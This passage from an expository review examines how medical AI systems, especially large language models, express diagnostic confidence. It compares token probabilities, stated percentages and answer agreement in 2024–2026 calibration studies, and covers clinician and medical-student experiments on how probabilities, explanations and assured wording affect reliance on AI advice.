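Patients with respiratory failure may have several conditions at once, so the software has to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. When its prediction about pneumonia is uncertain, the prediction set is "present or absent". This means much the same as a deferral, but a doctor may be less likely to mistake it for "probably absent". Pham, Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to electrocardiograms with up to 23 types of diagnosis, choosing the cutoff to limit the expected rate of missed findings. Their limit covers only findings that the software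 leaves off its list, so a doctor could still dismiss one that is on it.

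## Language models that state their own confidence to physicians

Conformal prediction needs a model that calculates a probability for each diagnosis. Image classifiers do this, but large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do not. They can still write "I am 90% confident". Whether that figure means anything depends on how the model produced it. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* that clinicians already use such models to check doses and compare treatments.

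### Why a chatbot has no single score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. These are probabilities of wordings, not of diseases. For example, a model might have a 45% chance of writing "heart attack" and a 45% chance of writing "myocardial infarction", which is the same disease. Together, the two wordings give a 90% chance that the model writes this diagnosis, but that may differ from how often such patients have the disease.

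One of the three substitutes researchers use is the probability of the answer's tokens. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model wrote the name in five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The first had a low probability, but after "Ant" the rest of the name was almost certain to follow, so the average was a reassuring 0.754. If each of the last four tokens had a probability of 0.9, the first had only 0.17. Multiplying the five probabilities instead of averaging them would then give 0.11, which reflects the uncertainty better but penalizes diseases with long names. This problem doesn't arise in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter.

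Another substitute is to ask the model for a percentage. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, but the rating is also generated text and may not match the probabilities the model used to generate the answer.

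The third is agreement across repeated answers. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently. If it chooses diagnosis A in 12 of 20 attempts and B in the other 8, the agreement is 60% for A and 40% for B. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies agreement by the model's average stated confidence. If that average is 80% when the model chooses A and 90% when it chooses B, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48 and B scores 0.4 × 90 = 36.

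Agreement among a model's repeated answers can mislead too. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only general symptoms such as fever. The model outputs "flu" almost every time because flu is common in its training data, although a cold or pneumonia would fit as well. Repeating a question 20 times also takes about 20 times as much computation.

### Which substitute works best

In 2024, a language model's token probabilities were clearly better than its stated confidence at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from American medical licensing exams. For GPT-4o, the best of them, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for stated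 confidence. All nine models typically stated a confidence of at least 90%, whether or not they were right.

It is hard to check whether this still holds because developers do not always release token probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for GPT-5, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, got only an incomplete set for GPT-6 Sol. Token probabilities may also be less useful for models that reason at length before answering, because the final answer letter then follows from text the model has already written.

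Han and colleagues compared the other two substitutes on 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases, using models from late 2025. The table shows the AUC, which measures how well each number separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement across 20 answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
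| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Gemini's stated confidence was almost useless, and agreement among its 20 answers was a much better measure. For the other two models, the differences between the two measures were well within the margin of error, so a hospital would have little reason to pay for 20 answers instead of one.

### Stated percentages in 2026

In the newest measurements, from late September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to give a probability for each answer option in several sets of medical questions.

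| Questions | Right answers | Average probability stated for the chosen answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,373 exam questions, some unanswerable | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.80 |
| 500 questions about research abstracts | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| 915 difficult published cases | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.77 |

GPT-6 Sol was overconfident on all three sets. On the exam questions, it gave a probability of at least 90% for 93% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 wrong ones. Its percentages were more useful on the difficult cases, where answers it rated at 90% or more were right 91% of the time and the others about 61% of the time.

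The overall exam result makes GPT-6 Sol look worse than it was on ordinary questions. The exam included 162 questions whose correct response was "I don't know or cannot answer", 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose that response for only 14 of the 162, so these questions account for 148 of its 237 errors. It answered 94.6% of the remaining questions correctly, so even if it had stated 100% confidence on every one of them, it would have been overconfident by only about 5 points.

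Slightly older models also estimated their own accuracy fairly well on ordinary exam questions. Boie and colleagues gave six models 2,000 questions. The stated confidence of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from their accuracy by about 6 points on average, and Gemini 2.5's differed by about 9. Averaged across models, the gap ranged from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each specialty had only 100 questions.

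Stated confidence with a small average error may still fail to identify wrong answers. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relationship between ChatGPT-5's stated confidence and whether it was right. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated their confidence at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 on average, and their ratings hardly changed with how sure dermatologists were about the same photographs. A clinic that referred patients to a dermatologist only when the model's confidence was low would miss many of the difficult cases.

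A built-in score can also be unreliable. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, writes no text and calculates a probability for each option the user supplies. On the exam questions, its average calibration error was 6 points, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Sol. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest probabilities, both models were right about 94% of the time. On the difficult cases, Jev was right only 60% of the time, and about a quarter of the answers it gave a probability of at least 90% were wrong.

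### When the right answer is missing

Exam questions usually supply all the necessary facts and list the right answer among the options. In clinical practice, patients may not mention a symptom, or a test result may not have arrived.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested how GPT-5 responds when the right answer is not among the options. On 500 ordinary questions, it was right 83% of the time and stated an average confidence of 81%. The researchers then replaced each right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose one of the remaining wrong answers 81% of the time, so its accuracy fell by 64 points, but its average confidence fell by only 12 points, to 69%.

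This test is a little unfair, because the questions still contained all the original information. "None of the above" would have been a more natural response, and GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 74% of the exam questions where it was the right answer. Warnings in the prompt that details might be missing also removed no information, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 82% to 84%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues criticize the models for staying confident despite these warnings, but lower confidence would have made GPT-5's calibration worse.

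Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier research in which GPT-4o recognized about half of the unanswerable questions when it was told that some questions had no answer, compared with 4% without that warning.

Ren and colleagues propose a method, MedConf, that bases the confidence score on the evidence. It looks up the typical symptoms of the suggested disease and checks which ones the patient has reported, which contradict what the patient said, and which nobody has mentioned. The model turns this list into a score. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model suggests appendicitis, but the score is only 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms are missing. MedConf predicted errors better than 27 existing methods, though only on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken. The list may be more useful to a physician than the score because it shows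 which symptoms to ask about next.

### Clinicians who did not want percentages

Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 American clinicians work through complex cases with a language model and found that they disliked both percentages and hedged wording. One said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence", because the number did not correspond to any decision they made. (It would correspond to one in the threshold model, but Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that few doctors use that model.) Another clinician, shown diagnoses ranked from "most likely" to "rare but possible", asked which one the model would choose.

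The clinicians objected to only some numbers. Five of them reviewed 14 designs for showing the same advice, and the most popular gave each antibiotic a score, such as 99 for linezolid. The score measured how well the drug suited the patient and was not a probability. The scores showed which drug to choose, whereas "63% confidence" left the decision to the clinicians. This group was very small, and a popular design may not improve accuracy. The radiologists in Tang and colleagues' experiment preferred a display that did not improve theirs.

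The clinicians' reading habits are a bigger problem for hedged wording. In about 70% of the recorded tasks, they skimmed the model's response for a drug name or a number instead of reading it all. A clinician who stops at the dose in the first paragraph will not see a warning about uncertainty in the third.

### Probabilities and explanations: 257 medical students

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested stated probabilities and explanations separately. They asked 257 Chinese medical students in their clinical years to diagnose 15 written cases each. Students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and could then redistribute them. The AI was correct about 73% of the time.

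The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of advice. Some saw a single diagnosis and others a list such as "60% B, 30% A, 10% C", each with or without an explanation of the clinical reasoning. The table shows the average number of points students finally gave the right diagnosis. The last column combines the two before it, weighted by how often the AI was right.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
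|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 89.0 | 10.4 | 68 |
| Probability list | 85.7 | 18.2 | 68 |
| Single diagnosis with explanation | 95.6 | 7.3 | 72 |
| Probability list with explanation | 91.7 | 11.6 | 70 |

Without explanations, the probability list made students less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They did about 3 points worse when it was right and about 8 points better when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out because the AI was usually right. A doctor might well prefer the list for a disease that is dangerous to miss, since it limits the damage from the AI's errors.

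Explanations had the opposite effect, making the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, as language-model explanations did for lay people in the dermatology experiment. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, but its main table gives 6.3 and 4.9.) The harm was greatest among students who started with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice. They initially gave the right diagnosis about 80 points, but only 36 after wrong advice without an explanation and 21 after wrong advice with one.

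Khanna and colleagues' results don't really support their claim that probabilities and explanations together cause the most overreliance when the AI is wrong. The explanation did more harm when students also saw probabilities (a loss of 6.6 points compared with 3.1), but the difference could easily be chance. Students who saw both still gave the right diagnosis more points than those who saw a single explained diagnosis (11.6 compared with 7.3), so the explanation weakened the protection that the probabilities provided but didn't remove it.

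They suggest showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. That would work only if the AI's confidence were usually lower when it is wrong. With a threshold of 90%, GPT-6 Sol would have explained 93% of its answers to the exam questions, including three quarters of the wrong ones.

### Assured prose as an undeclared confidence display

A language model's response can sound certain even when it gives no percentage. "This is appendicitis" sounds more certain than "this could be appendicitis", and a fluent paragraph of reasons may sound more certain still. If physicians take this wording as a sign of reliability, they are relying on an uncalibrated signal of confidence.

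The students' behaviour is the best evidence that this happens. They relied more on explained advice even when it was wrong, and became more certain of their final answers. But the explanations added medical reasons as well as fluent prose, and a student may reasonably be persuaded by those reasons. To isolate the effect of tone, an experiment would have to give the same diagnosis and reasons in both assured and hedged wording. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance on a language model's answers, which suggests that wording matters, though it may matter less to clinicians who skim.

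Assured wording does harm mainly when the model is wrong. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, 88% of the most serious errors came with high stated confidence. The study measured the certainty the models reported, not how assured their sentences sounded to readers, and the models tested included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

Hedging is useful only if it is specific. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a low mark to "please consult a doctor" and a higher one to a response that names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray. The best responses also suggest how to resolve it. According to the paper, a good mark does not establish that a model is calibrated. A developer could test the model's wording as it would a numerical confidence score, by collecting the diagnoses the model called "probable"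 and counting how many were right.

Citations can also make an answer seem more reliable. Rahdari and colleagues cite research in which clinicians trusted a decision support system more when a language model's responses included references. But a reference showing that a drug works for pneumonia doesn't establish that a particular patient has pneumonia.

Agreement between the AI and the clinician is another such signal. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. The screen showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with brief arguments for and against it. Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Nearly all said that seeing the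 AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. But when physicians went first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's response, and rose in 36%.

The AI's agreement with physicians was also less independent than it looked. Physicians who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI went first. A physician who took this agreement as confirmation would count their own opinion twice, much like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The software could avoid this by producing its list before it receives the physician's answers.
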